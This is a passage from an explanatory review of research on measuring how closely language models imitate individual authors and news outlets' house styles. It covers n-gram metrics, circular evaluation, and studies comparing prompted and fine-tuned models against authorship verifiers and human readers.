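Two common measures can show whether a model has copied from the author. Both use n-grams, here sequences of n words. For example, if the author wrote "the rain fell on the old town" and a model writes "the rain fell on the quiet harbor", the two texts share the 5-gram "the rain fell on the".

- The n-gram Jaccard index is the number of different n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Each sentence has five 3-grams, and three of them are the same, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43.
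- BLEU is based on the share of the generated text's n-grams that also appear in the reference. For n from 1 to 4, the shares here are 5/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4. BLEU takes their geometric mean, which is 0.61, and lowers it if the generated text is shorter than the reference. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

The Jaccard index works poorly when the texts differ greatly in length. A 1,000-word passage copied entirely from a 100,000-word novel would have an index of only about 0.01. The share of the passage's n-grams that also appear in the novel would be 100%, which would reveal the copying. Some overlap is normal, so a good baseline is the overlap between two of the author's own books.

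Wang, Lau and colleagues used BLEU to check imitations of 30 book authors. Each model had to tell a given story in an author's style. The style score is based on how often six classifiers named the right author, and the content score on how well the text followed the given story:

| System | Style | Content | BLEU against the author's training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
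| StyleTunedLM | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| ASTRAPOP | 46.0 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| EDITORS with warm-up | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model had a warm-up on the authors' original passages. The version with the warm-up overlapped much more with the training texts and followed the given story less well, but the style scores don't reflect this because they are almost the same for both versions.

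ASTRAPOP, which is trained with rewards for style, scored well on style but mostly did not produce the requested stories. When asked for a story about stranded survivors in the style of the American novelist Hamlin Garland, it wrote a dialogue about Mrs. Lambert, Serviss and Clarke, who are all characters in Garland's novel *The Tyranny of the Dark*.

A generated text can score too high even when it shares little wording with the reference text. In Jung and An's study, only one test output shared a 40-character sequence with the training text used as its reference. The adapted models still scored too high against texts they had been trained on, and masking every shared eight-character sequence reduced this advantage only from 0.52 to 0.43 on the verifier's scale.

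### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if the measure that helped to train or select a generator also grades it. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) provide a clear case in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They trained a style judge, an embedding network that scores how similar two texts are in style, and then trained a model to write like Twain, Austen, Dickens or Hardy. For each plot, the model produced 16 stories, the judge compared them with a passage from the target author's book, and training made the higher-scoring stories more likely. The judge's score made up 60% of the reward.

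The same judge graded the finished models, which averaged 0.893 out of 1, compared with 0.516 for a much larger OpenAI model without this training. Some improvement in this score was almost certain, because training favored anything that raised it, including text the judge mistakenly scored too high.

The Austen model's average of 0.984 looks too good. A score of 1 means a similarity that only a quarter of genuine same-author pairs exceed, so the judge probably scored most of the model's stories as closer to *Pride and Prejudice* than one book by an author usually is to another. The team kept *Pride and Prejudice* out of the judge's training, but this does not make the judge independent of the generator. They acknowledge that the judge's scores may partly reflect shared words and meaning.

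Selecting outputs can cause the same problem. Jung and An generated several versions of each comment and chose the one with the highest verifier score. The chosen versions were 2.7 chrF points less similar to the real comments than the default output was. Selection improved the result, by 1.6 points, only when the researchers first discarded versions that missed the content or copied a training text.

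An evaluation can be circular even with a new measure if its reference texts were used to train the model. Jung and An used the same verifier to score adapted models' output and the author's real comment against reference texts. The output scored 0.32 below the real comment when the reference was a text from the adapter's training, and 0.70 below when the references were four texts the adapter had never seen. On LUAR, imitations of English Wikipedia users scored above the real comments with training references and about the same with unseen ones.

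Jung and An did not detect this inflation in adapters trained on 32 texts instead of eight, or in LUAR scores for a model that had only seen the references in its prompt. The second result is reassuring about Gupta and Ishihara's study, which compared each generated review with the reviews in the model's prompt.

The remedy is to use evaluators that played no part in training the generator or selecting its outputs, and to compare the imitations with several of the target's texts that the generator has not seen. The choice of evaluator mattered for TinyStyler, a small model that takes Wegmann's embedding of the target author as input. Comparing its output with texts it had already seen raised its score on that embedding but had no detectable effect on its score on LUAR, a different authorship embedding.

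Sawant combined LUAR with function-word frequencies and a language-model judge from a different model family than the generator. *PersonalBench* (2026) also uses three kinds of evaluation. It prompts its judge about style traits and authorship separately, because combining the questions changed the answers.

Using several evaluators helps less if they have the same weaknesses. Four of the six classifiers used to evaluate EDITORS were built with EDITORS. The other two, based on BERT and STAR, ranked the systems in the same order, which makes the result more credible. But all six were trained on books by the same 30 authors, so a character's name copied from one of those books could mislead all of them.

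### The case against removing all content

Removing all content to control for topic would also remove some of an author's style, which includes what they choose to describe and the words they choose for it. For example, a travel writer may have a recognizable habit of describing every city through its food, and masking the nouns would delete it. Wang, Lau and colleagues argue that methods that remove content aggressively lose information that helps identify authors, so EDITORS removes only part of the content.

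According to Wang, the linguist Jack Grieve argues that stylometry detects differences in register, the kind of language people use in a particular situation. In Grieve's example, the analysis could distinguish two opinion columnists from similar backgrounds at the same newspaper mainly because each had chosen a slightly different register. If Grieve is right, a test that removed every effect of subject and situation might also remove much of what distinguishes authors.

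Researchers have tried to separate style from topic inside the neural network. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses one encoder for style and another for content, and trains them to be independent. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which analyzed 40,000 authors in four genres, concludes that there is "no perfect way" to separate topic from style. Its models did worse on Reddit communities absent from the training data, even though they used an embedding designed to ignore topic.

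How much content to remove depends on what the imitation is for. A test of whether a forged chapter could pass as a novelist's own should keep the novelist's usual subjects and vocabulary, but not sentences copied from her books. When testing whether a model can write about a new subject in her style, the researcher should hold the content fixed, because her usual subjects and vocabulary would distort the score.

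## How closely models match individual authors

Prompted language models rarely match a particular person's writing closely. In most experiments, their imitations differ from the target author's texts at least as much as an unrelated person's texts do. Fine-tuned models do better, according to both classifiers and human readers. One study reports near-perfect imitation from prompting alone, but its test seems much easier to pass than those in the other studies.

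### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara gave each model three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They did this for 100 reviewers, with two separate sets of three reviews per person, and used two prompts with each set. The simple prompt told the model to learn the writing style. The complex one also named features to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews, in December 2025 or January 2026.

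A review passed if its LUAR distance from the examples was below the same-author threshold of 0.265. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the simple prompt and the second for the complex one:

| Source of the reviews | Mean distance from the examples | Passed | Sentences identical to one in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
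| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |
| The reviewers themselves | 0.13 | 100% | 58 |

The last row compares each person's reviews with one another. The figure is 100% because Gupta and Ishihara chose only people whose reviews all lay within the threshold of each other.

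Over both prompts, Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time and the other models between 0% and 2.5%. Roughly one in ten pairs of reviews by unrelated people falls below the threshold by chance, so a stranger's review would have passed more often than a review from any model except Gemini. Reviews by unrelated people are 0.371 apart on average. Claude Opus 4.5's reviews were about that far from the target author's, and those from the GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok were further away.

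The more detailed prompt made little difference for most models, bringing them closer by 0.01 or 0.02. It did not change GPT 5.2's result and made Grok's clearly worse.

### Gemini 3 Pro's copying

Gemini 3 Pro's lead comes with a large amount of copied text. It copied 743 sentences across 200 reviews, or between three and four per review. Telling it not to copy reduced the count only to 690, also across 200 reviews. The reviewers repeat themselves too, but only 58 sentences in one half of their reviews also appeared in the other half.

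Many other sentences were nearly identical. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini's review on another subject contained the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit".

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's results. Gemini's reviews were closer to the target author when they shared more words with the examples, while similarity of meaning had no significant effect. Claude Opus 4.5 showed neither pattern. A more direct test would be to delete the copied sentences and measure the distances again. The paper does not report such a test, so it is unknown how many of Gemini's reviews would still pass. Among the models that did not copy heavily, Claude had the best score, at 2.5%.

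Nearly all the other models had the opposite problem and repeated fewer of the reviewer's sentences than the reviewer did. A good imitation would include some of a person's stock phrases, such as "I would buy this again", but a ban on copying discourages this. The complex prompt cut the number of identical sentences from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro and from 38 to 2 for Grok.

### Which authors are easier to imitate

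Authors who write consistently were easier to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara measured how far apart each person's six reviews were and how far the imitations were from those reviews. They compared the two distances using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

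The measurement itself may produce some of this relationship. If a person's example reviews lie far apart, no new review can be close to all of them. Both sets of distances also came from the same embedding. Gupta and Ishihara avoided that overlap when they tested the effect of topic, but not here. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent of 2,144, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whose style varies a lot.

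Distinctive authors were neither easier nor harder to imitate. The researchers measured distinctiveness as the distance from an author's average vector to that of the nearest other author. Its correlation with imitation quality ranged from −0.16 to 0.13 and was not significant for any model. If both results hold up, an ordinary but steady style is easier to imitate than an unusual but changeable one. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that people who want to hide their authorship should vary their style, which may work better than writing blandly.

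### Recognizable imitations that resemble nobody

*PersonalBench* (August 2026) used 50 bloggers who wrote between 1999 and 2004. The main generator was Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba that is much smaller than the commercial models in the review study. It wrote five posts per blogger, each from a neutral summary of a real post, under four conditions:

- **Summary only:** the model had no information about the blogger.
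- **Samples:** the prompt included five of the blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style.
- **Profile:** Qwen first described the blogger's style from up to ten posts, then wrote from the description without seeing the posts.
- **Contrast:** the prompt included posts by the blogger, posts by three other people to avoid sounding like, and figures such as average sentence length.

The table gives the LUAR similarity to the blogger's real posts, along with two scores from another language model that acted as judge:

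| Posts | LUAR similarity | Style traits the judge found | Judged to be by the blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Samples | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Contrast | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| Real posts by the blogger | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |
| Real posts by other bloggers | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |

All four kinds of imitation were less similar to the blogger's writing than other bloggers' posts were. Samples raised similarity by 0.024, about 9% of the gap between posts written from a summary alone and the blogger's own posts.

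Yet LUAR could tell imitations of different bloggers apart. Its AUC was 0.918 for distinguishing pairs of generated texts with the same target from pairs with different targets, but only 0.632 for matching generated texts to real posts by their target rather than by another blogger.

Both results are possible because the model's own style is the same in every imitation. Suppose that an embedding had only three numbers. The first is a feature of all English prose, the second is negative for people and positive for the model, and the third is positive for author A and negative for author B:

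- author A: (3, −3, 2)
- author B: (3, −3, −2)
- imitation of A: (8, 2, 1)
- imitation of B: (8, 2, −1)

The cosine similarity between authors A and B is 0.64. The imitation of A has a similarity of 0.51 to A and 0.41 to B, so B is closer to A than the imitation is. The vectors for the two imitations differ only in their third number, which depends on the author being imitated. A test that compares imitations with each other can use this small difference because their second number is the same. In a comparison with real texts, the second number makes every imitation less similar to every human author.

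Subject matter may account for part of the 0.918. All the texts for one target started from summaries of that person's posts, so they probably shared subjects as well as an imitated style.

The low similarity to real posts also has causes other than style. Qwen wrote two or three paragraphs of ordinary prose each time, whereas one blogger's real post was mostly a list of links and another's quoted a whole poem. Similarity also depends on the model. In a smaller test with GLM-4 32B, average similarity ranged from 0.417 to 0.576 depending on the condition, a much wider range than Qwen's but still below the 0.626 for unrelated people. The review study found similar results with far stronger models, so Qwen's size is unlikely to be the main explanation.

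### A leaking prompt and a circular judge

The wording of the prompt can make a model seem able to match an author's style. In an early version of *PersonalBench*, each prompt contained the first sentence of the blogger's real post. The judge, GLM-4 32B, rated 50% of Qwen's posts as possibly by the blogger, even though Qwen had no other information about the blogger. Replacing the first sentence with a neutral summary reduced this to 22%.

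The leak also made it look as if adding sample posts worsened the imitations. Samples lowered the score for style traits by 8 points when the prompt contained first sentences, but raised it by 5 when the prompt contained neutral summaries instead.

Even with clean prompts, the judge and LUAR gave different results. To score traits, the judge read ten of the blogger's posts, listed five features of the style, and checked whether each new post had them. The profile method scored 54% on this measure, against 38% for no information, but the two conditions were only 0.018 apart on LUAR.

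The profile method had an unfair advantage. One language model described the blogger's style for the generator and another described it for the judge, so the generator was in effect following a checklist much like the judge's. Its posts had more of the listed traits than the blogger's real posts did (43%).

The judge's scores are weak evidence. The judge found the traits in other people's posts almost as often (39%) as in the blogger's own. When it listed traits three times for each of ten bloggers, the lists overlapped little (average Jaccard index 0.22). It also accepted 36% of the posts from the contrast method but only 30% of real posts. Across all 1,000 generated posts, the trait score had almost no correlation with LUAR similarity (0.01).

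### Email, news, forums and blogs

The kind of writing affects the result as well. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025 on four genres. The table shows how often an author classifier ranked the right person among its top five candidates. The last column is the rescaled score, with real texts as the ceiling and texts from a summary alone as the floor:

| Genre | Real texts | GPT-4o, five samples | GPT-4o, summary only | Chance | Rescaled score |
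|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 150 authors | 79.8% | 59.7% | 28.6% | 3.3% | 0.61 |
| Blog posts, 100 authors | 95.5% | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5% | 0.28 |
| News articles, 50 authors | 94.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Forum posts, 100 authors | 89.7% | 27.1% | 18.8% | 5% | 0.12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres, such as news and email, but struggle with blogs and forums. The rescaled scores support this for email but provide little evidence about news, because the classifier recognized most journalists by the subjects they covered.

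Email may be easier to imitate because people open and close their messages in fixed ways, which a model can learn from a few samples. Blog and forum posts vary more, even when the same person writes them.

Going from two samples to ten changed the scores very little. Using samples on the same subject as the new text, rather than random ones, lowered the top-five figure from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blog posts, on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one subject show too little of the author's range.

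### Why verification systems rejected GPT-4o's imitations

Baoyi Zeng and Andrea Nini came to a more negative conclusion about the same model, GPT-4o, in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (March 2026). They tested emails, text messages and tweets. In each genre, GPT-4o imitated every target author by rewriting the same source text, which someone else had written, so the content gave no clue to the target.

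This design explains much of the conflict between results on email. The verification model that Wang and colleagues used accepted 96% of GPT-4o's emails as the target author's, but it also accepted 85% of those written without any samples of that author's writing, probably because each email had the same content as the real one it was compared with.

Zeng and Nini tried four prompts with GPT-4o. The first was a single instruction with examples. The second had the model write detailed instructions and then follow them. The third told it to act as an expert mimic and listed features to watch, such as punctuation and spelling mistakes. The fourth had it draft several plans and texts and vote for the best.

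Six verification methods then scored each imitation with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favors the target author, negative if it favors someone else and near zero if it is inconclusive. The great majority of scores were negative, and none of the four prompts was consistently better than the others. Scores were least conclusive for emails and most conclusive for tweets.

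Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for other employees' messages. The rate for n-gram tracing, which looks for shared sequences of nine characters, was 40% higher. However, AdHominem, an older neural network, gave scores close to zero, and two methods without neural networks were slightly worse at rejecting imitations than other people's texts.

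Zeng and Nini found a likely reason in the vocabulary. They measured repetition in three ways, including the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. By all three measures, GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the target authors' in every genre. People reuse the same words and constructions, and a method that looks for an author's recurring phrases will find few of them in varied text. Most of the generated Amazon reviews had few repeated sentences, which fits this explanation.

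The explanation is tentative. The researchers did not test whether more repetitive imitations would pass. They also used only one source text per genre, so an odd feature of that text could have affected every imitation. They acknowledge that LUAR and STAR may have been partly detecting machine writing. If so, a rejection could mean that traces of GPT-4o's own style remained, even if it had reproduced the author's habits. Attacks designed to defeat verification systems have succeeded more often than these simple prompts.

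### Famous authors

A model has an advantage with famous authors because their work may be in its training data. Zeng and Nini cite several studies in which models approximated well-known styles, including Mikros's (2025) study of GPT-4o and literary authors. They warn that memorized text may partly explain these results.

Even so, imitations of famous authors were not much better in *Decoding AI Authorship* (March 2026). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, wrote poems in the style of Whitman and Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Trump and Obama. The prompts gave only a name and a subject. Classifiers easily told the imitations from the real texts, and one that used only eight features did about as well as a BERT classifier. The most useful feature was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The imitations were closer to the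 real texts on simpler measures, such as readability.

In this study the generated texts used a less varied vocabulary than the real ones, which seems to contradict Zeng and Nini. Gemini's 3,000 Trump tweets contained about 600 different words, while 3,000 real tweets contained about 5,000. One reason is that the generated tweets were all about economics or health care. But the generated poems took their subjects from real ones, and the type-token ratio of Claude's Whitman poems was still less than half of Whitman's (0.054 against 0.115).

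The two findings are compatible because the studies measured variety over different amounts of text. Zeng and Nini compared single texts of equal length, while *Decoding AI Authorship* counted words across whole collections. A model can avoid repeating itself within a text and still use the same words in the next one. An investigator might therefore notice too much variety in one suspicious message but too little across a thousand.

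### A study with near-perfect matches

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report far better imitations of student essays. They tested five open models, and the table shows the percentage of texts that their verification system attributed to the target author:

| Model | Statistical profile only | One paragraph | Two paragraphs | First half of an essay to continue |
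|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6% | 74% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 78% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 68% | 99% | 99.9% |

Neither better models nor more sample text can explain these results. All five models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and most are much weaker than GPT 5.2, which never passed in the review study. They had only two paragraphs of sample text, much less than the 2,100 words of reviews that Gupta and Ishihara supplied.

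The task explains some of the difference. Continuing someone's essay is easier than starting a new text because the subject, tone and key terms are already there. Wang and colleagues tried a milder version, adding up to 50 words from the opening of the real text to the prompt. A detector then labeled more of the results as human, up from 9% to 22% for blog posts. But the top-five attribution figure for blog posts fell from 44% to 39%, and the share that passed verification fell from 19% to 15%. A human opening therefore does not guarantee a match, although the tests are not equivalent, since half an essay is much longer than 50 words.

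The verification system is probably the main cause. Its same-author training pairs were the first and last 500 words of a single essay. These passages share a subject, while passages from two different essays usually do not. The system also represents texts partly with a general sentence encoder, a network that responds to meaning. It may therefore have learned to recognize whether two passages could belong to the same essay. An imitation can meet that condition much more easily than it can pass as the same author's work on a different subject.

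Shared subject matter cannot fully explain the pass rates, because the prompt with one paragraph told the model to choose a different topic, and 68% to 95% of the results still passed. It would help to know how often an imitation of one student also passes as the work of another, and how often two essays by one student on different subjects pass, but the paper includes neither comparison. Running the generated essays through LUAR would show how much the choice of test matters.

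Jemama and Kumar found that generated texts that passed as a student's work were still far more predictable than the student's real writing. The students' essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 under GPT-2, and the generated ones about 15 or 16. About 90% of the generated texts had a perplexity of 20 or less, compared with about 15% of the human ones.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Fine-tuned models score much higher than prompted ones when classifiers do the judging. In the imitation tests for EDITORS, Wang, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on books by 30 authors. It then continued five-word openings in the style of each author. The table shows how often six classifiers, each based on a different model, named the right author, for real passages as well as for imitations:

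| Classifier | Real passages | EDITORS | StyleTunedLM | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 82% | 59% | 57% | 18% |
| Mistral | 73% | 56% | 55% | 15% |
| Gemma | 65% | 60% | 58% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 53% | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| STAR | 53% | 41% | 36% | 20% |
| BERT | 43% | 67% | 63% | 39% |
| Average | 62% | 56.5% | 53% | 24% |

Chance is 3.3%, so GPT-4 clearly reproduced some traits of these authors' writing, but both fine-tuned models scored more than twice as high. The gap was wider in the tests with given stories, where EDITORS scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 11%.

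On average, EDITORS scored close to real passages, and the BERT classifier identified the right author more often for the imitations than for the authors' own writing, though even a perfect imitation should be no easier to recognize than the original. The imitations were probably easier to recognize because the imitator and the classifiers were trained on the same books, while the real passages came from books the classifiers had not seen. The model may also exaggerate an author's most obvious habits.

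Wegmann's embedding and StyleDistance, which are independent of EDITORS, gave the same ranking with much lower scores. In the test with given stories, they assigned 20% and 23% of the EDITORS passages to the right author, compared with 6% and 5% for GPT-4. In the attribution tests, they had assigned only 5% and 12% of real passages to the right author, so here too the EDITORS imitations were easier to recognize than real passages.

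EDITORS did not get its score by copying whole sentences, as Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done. In the passages with given stories, less than 1% of the characters were in runs of 25 or more that also appeared in the author's training books, and the longest run was 44 characters. Short phrases overlapped more. For the continuations, the BLEU score against the training books was 27 for EDITORS, 40 for StyleTunedLM and 4 for GPT-4. The paper doesn't report how much an author's own books overlap with each other, so it is hard to judge whether the overlap is too high.

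Bloggers were harder to imitate than novelists, even with fine-tuning. In a test with ten bloggers, classifiers attributed 38% of EDITORS posts and 22% of StyleTunedLM posts to the right blogger, compared with 10% expected by chance. Classifiers of the same six kinds were right for about 86% of real posts. Fine-tuning therefore helps models imitate everyday writers too, but classifiers still match the generated posts to the right person far less often than real ones.

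These results don't show how far fine-tuning is ahead of the best prompting today, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Wang, Lau and colleagues did not test newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 on the same authors. Comparisons within a single model are fairer and suggest a smaller gap. In the StyleTunedLM tests on Llama 2, for example, prompting scored 69% and fine-tuning 88%.

### What human readers thought

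Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used human readers to test how closely models match individual authors. AI models and writers trained in creative-writing programs each wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which.

The experts strongly preferred the human writers' passages to those from prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models. For faithfulness to the author's style, the odds ratio was 0.16, where 1 means no preference and lower values favor the human. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the ratio rose to 8.16, strongly favoring the AI. For writing quality, it rose from 0.13 to 1.87, so the experts also came to prefer the AI, but much less strongly. Ordinary readers had mixed views of the prompted passages and also moved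 toward the AI after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning thus beats prompting with both readers and classifiers. But the classifiers compared imitations with the author's own writing, while the readers compared them with other people's imitations. The readers' preference therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a skilled human imitator, but not that readers would mistake its work for the author's.

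For prompted models, human readers can be easier to fool than software. Gupta and Ishihara cite two studies in which people failed to notice that a model was imitating someone, and they point out that the recipient of a fake message may not look closely at its style. The same was true before language models. Zeng and Nini describe how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists later showed that he used them in a different grammatical role.

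## Testing for the house style of a newspaper or news agency

A language model can imitate a person or a news outlet. To imitate an outlet, it has to match the outlet's house style, the regular habits of wording, format and structure that its articles share. Outlets write some of these habits down. The BBC News style guide has over 1,200 rules, according to *Accuracy, trust, and style* (Cooper, 2025). Some rules are very specific. ASBPE's *Bloomberg Law Testing AI-Powered Stylebook Assistant* (2024) explains that journalists at Bloomberg Law, a legal news service, must not put quotation marks around "Big Four" when they write about the four large accounting firms.

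### How an outlet differs from an author

A style guide does not make an outlet's many writers write alike. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) counted grammatical constructions in opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* and in versions that six language models from 2023 generated from the headline and first three words. The 12 reporters with the most text differed from one another more than they differed from a model. The human paragraphs also contained informal expressions, such as "haven't", that the models' versions lacked.

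The researchers suggest that a model writes like an average of human writers. An average is usually closer to each writer than the writers are to each other. If two reporters have the style vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4), their cosine similarity is 8/17, or 0.47, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), has a similarity of 0.86 to each. A bland article can therefore be close to an outlet's average style without imitating the outlet.

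Outlets also have fixed formats and their own mix of subjects. In *SHAPED*, Zhang, Ding and Soricut (2018) looked for sentences that report a plan and end with a source and a weekday, as in "the minister said Tuesday". About 15% of articles from Taiwan's Central News Agency contained this pattern, compared with 2% of those from a joint news service of the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*.

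Newspapers also print articles they did not write. *Southern Newswires* (McRae, 2025) found about 9.6 million news agency articles in newspapers from the American South between 1960 and 1975. These came from about 1.8 million different dispatches, so each dispatch appeared more than five times on average. Local editors often shortened or changed the text but kept the agency's byline, so the result mixes two house styles. Reprints can also inflate a classifier's score, because copies of one dispatch may end up in both the training and the test data.

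### Classifiers for AP, UPI and NEA

McRae trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of three agencies: the Associated Press (AP), United Press International (UPI) and the Newspaper Enterprise Association (NEA). Each is a version of BERT trained on 1,000 articles from its agency and 3,000 from other sources. The F1 scores were 0.9925 for AP, 0.9999 for UPI and 0.9876 for NEA. A classifier that always answered "no" would have an F1 of 0, so the 1:3 ratio does not explain these scores.

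The input is a likelier explanation. The classifiers read only the headline, the byline and the first 100 characters of each article. Here is an invented AP opening of exactly 100 characters:

> WASHINGTON (AP) — The Senate voted Tuesday to send the highway bill back to committee after two days

It contains 15 words of prose and a label that identifies the agency. The byline may name the agency too. McRae also found the training articles by searching for agency bylines and markers such as "(AP)", so the classifiers could use the same clues that had determined the correct answers. An F1 of 0.9999 means roughly one error for every 5,000 UPI articles, which is plausible if the classifier recognized a printed label but not if it relied on differences in prose.

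This doesn't matter for sorting an archive, which was McRae's aim. But a generated article could probably pass as AP copy by opening with "(AP)", whatever followed. Running the classifiers on article bodies without labels would show how well they recognize each agency's prose, but McRae reports no such test. The paper's main text describes a different version that takes the whole article as input, but the F1 scores appear with the description of the short input.

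### Early tests of generated headlines

In SHAPED, Zhang and colleagues used the publisher's identity as a proxy for style. They trained a neural network to write headlines for about four million articles from Agence France-Presse (AFP), AP, the *New York Times* and China's Xinhua. The network had one part trained on all four publishers and a separate part for each publisher.

The researchers scored the generated headlines with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a generated headline and the real one share in the same order. SHAPED scored 37.5, and a network without the publisher-specific parts scored 36.5. To test whether the gain came from subject matter, the researchers replaced names and many other nouns with placeholders. SHAPED still scored higher, by 1.5 points (61.7 against 60.2), so the gain did not depend on names.

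ROUGE-L cannot show whether a headline has the right style. A headline can score low in perfect Xinhua style if its words differ from those of the real one, or score well in the wrong style if it contains the right names. The team's network included a classifier that identified the publisher about 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the classifier took the original articles as input, not the generated headlines, so its accuracy does not show that the headlines matched their publishers' styles.

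De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues (2021), in *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing*, did test the generated headlines. Their networks rewrote headlines from the left-wing Italian newspaper *la Repubblica* in the style of the right-wing *Il Giornale*, and the other way round. Three classifiers checked each rewrite:

| Classifier | What it decides | F1 on real headlines |
|---|---|---|
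| Main | Which newspaper the headline comes from | about 0.80 |
| Headline–headline | Whether the old and new headlines have the same content | 0.96 |
| Headline–article | Whether the new headline fits the article | about 0.97 |

A rewrite succeeded if it passed both content checks and reversed the main classifier's prediction. To limit the influence of topic, the team matched articles from the two newspapers by date and vocabulary, which gave about 20,000 close pairs.

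The content checks were necessary because one system reversed the main classifier's label for 84% of headlines but kept the original content in only 54% of its rewrites. The best system passed all three checks about 50% of the time. Real headlines, used as an upper bound, passed 74% or 78% of the time, depending on the direction, so the best system reached about two-thirds of that bound.

The study has no lower baseline for comparison, such as headlines from a third newspaper. Matching the events also does not remove political slant, so the main classifier may have learned which politicians each newspaper criticizes. Whether slant belongs to house style depends on what the imitation is for. Human judges could not have settled the matter, because in an earlier experiment with the same two newspapers, three people identified the right one for only 57% to 62% of headlines and seldom agreed with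 each other.

### Whole articles by publisher

Wang, Chang and Peng (2024), in *Style-News*, generated whole articles. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on news texts that each began with the publisher's name. Alongside it they trained a style discriminator, a second network that learned to identify the publisher of a text. A separate classifier then judged the finished articles. The table shows how often it named the intended publisher:

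| System | CNN or *Daily Mail* | Five publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Ordinary GPT-2, not told the publisher | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| Style-News | 96.1% | 59.4% |

Ordinary GPT-2 provides a baseline, which is very high with two publishers. Its prompts contained a summary of a real article, whose subject or wording could reveal the publisher. The score was probably also raised because the publishers had uneven numbers of articles. Another system in the study had an accuracy of 89% but an F1 of only 0.52, which is typical when a classifier assigns nearly every text to the more common publisher.

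The test with five publishers is more informative, because Style-News scored 12 points above the floor. But the five included Reuters and the far-right site Breitbart, which differ in subjects and politics as well as in style.

Nine people also rated the articles' style from 1 to 3 after reading samples from the publisher. Style-News averaged 2.44 and ordinary GPT-2 averaged 1.67. The raters scored only a few articles per system. They scored no real ones, so we can use the ratings to rank the systems but not to tell how close the best one came to the publisher's own articles.

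### When house style misleads a detector

An outlet's style can also affect tests that are meant to measure something else. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) introduces a collection of generated texts for testing AI-text detectors. Eleven models wrote news articles as journalists from four British outlets (*The Times*, *The Sunday Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Daily Telegraph*) and four American ones (Fox News, CNN, ABC and NBC).

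Thorat and Caines scored the detectors with a strict form of AUC that counts only the range in which a detector catches at least half of the generated texts and wrongly flags at most 5% of the human ones. Seven existing detectors averaged between 81.7 and 82.9 for the British outlets and between 83.9 and 85.5 for the American ones.

The researchers think British spelling is the likely cause. Two detectors trained on a large dataset that includes alternative spellings did equally well on both groups, as did the detectors trained on DACTYL. Converting the British spellings to American ones and running the detectors again would test this explanation directly.

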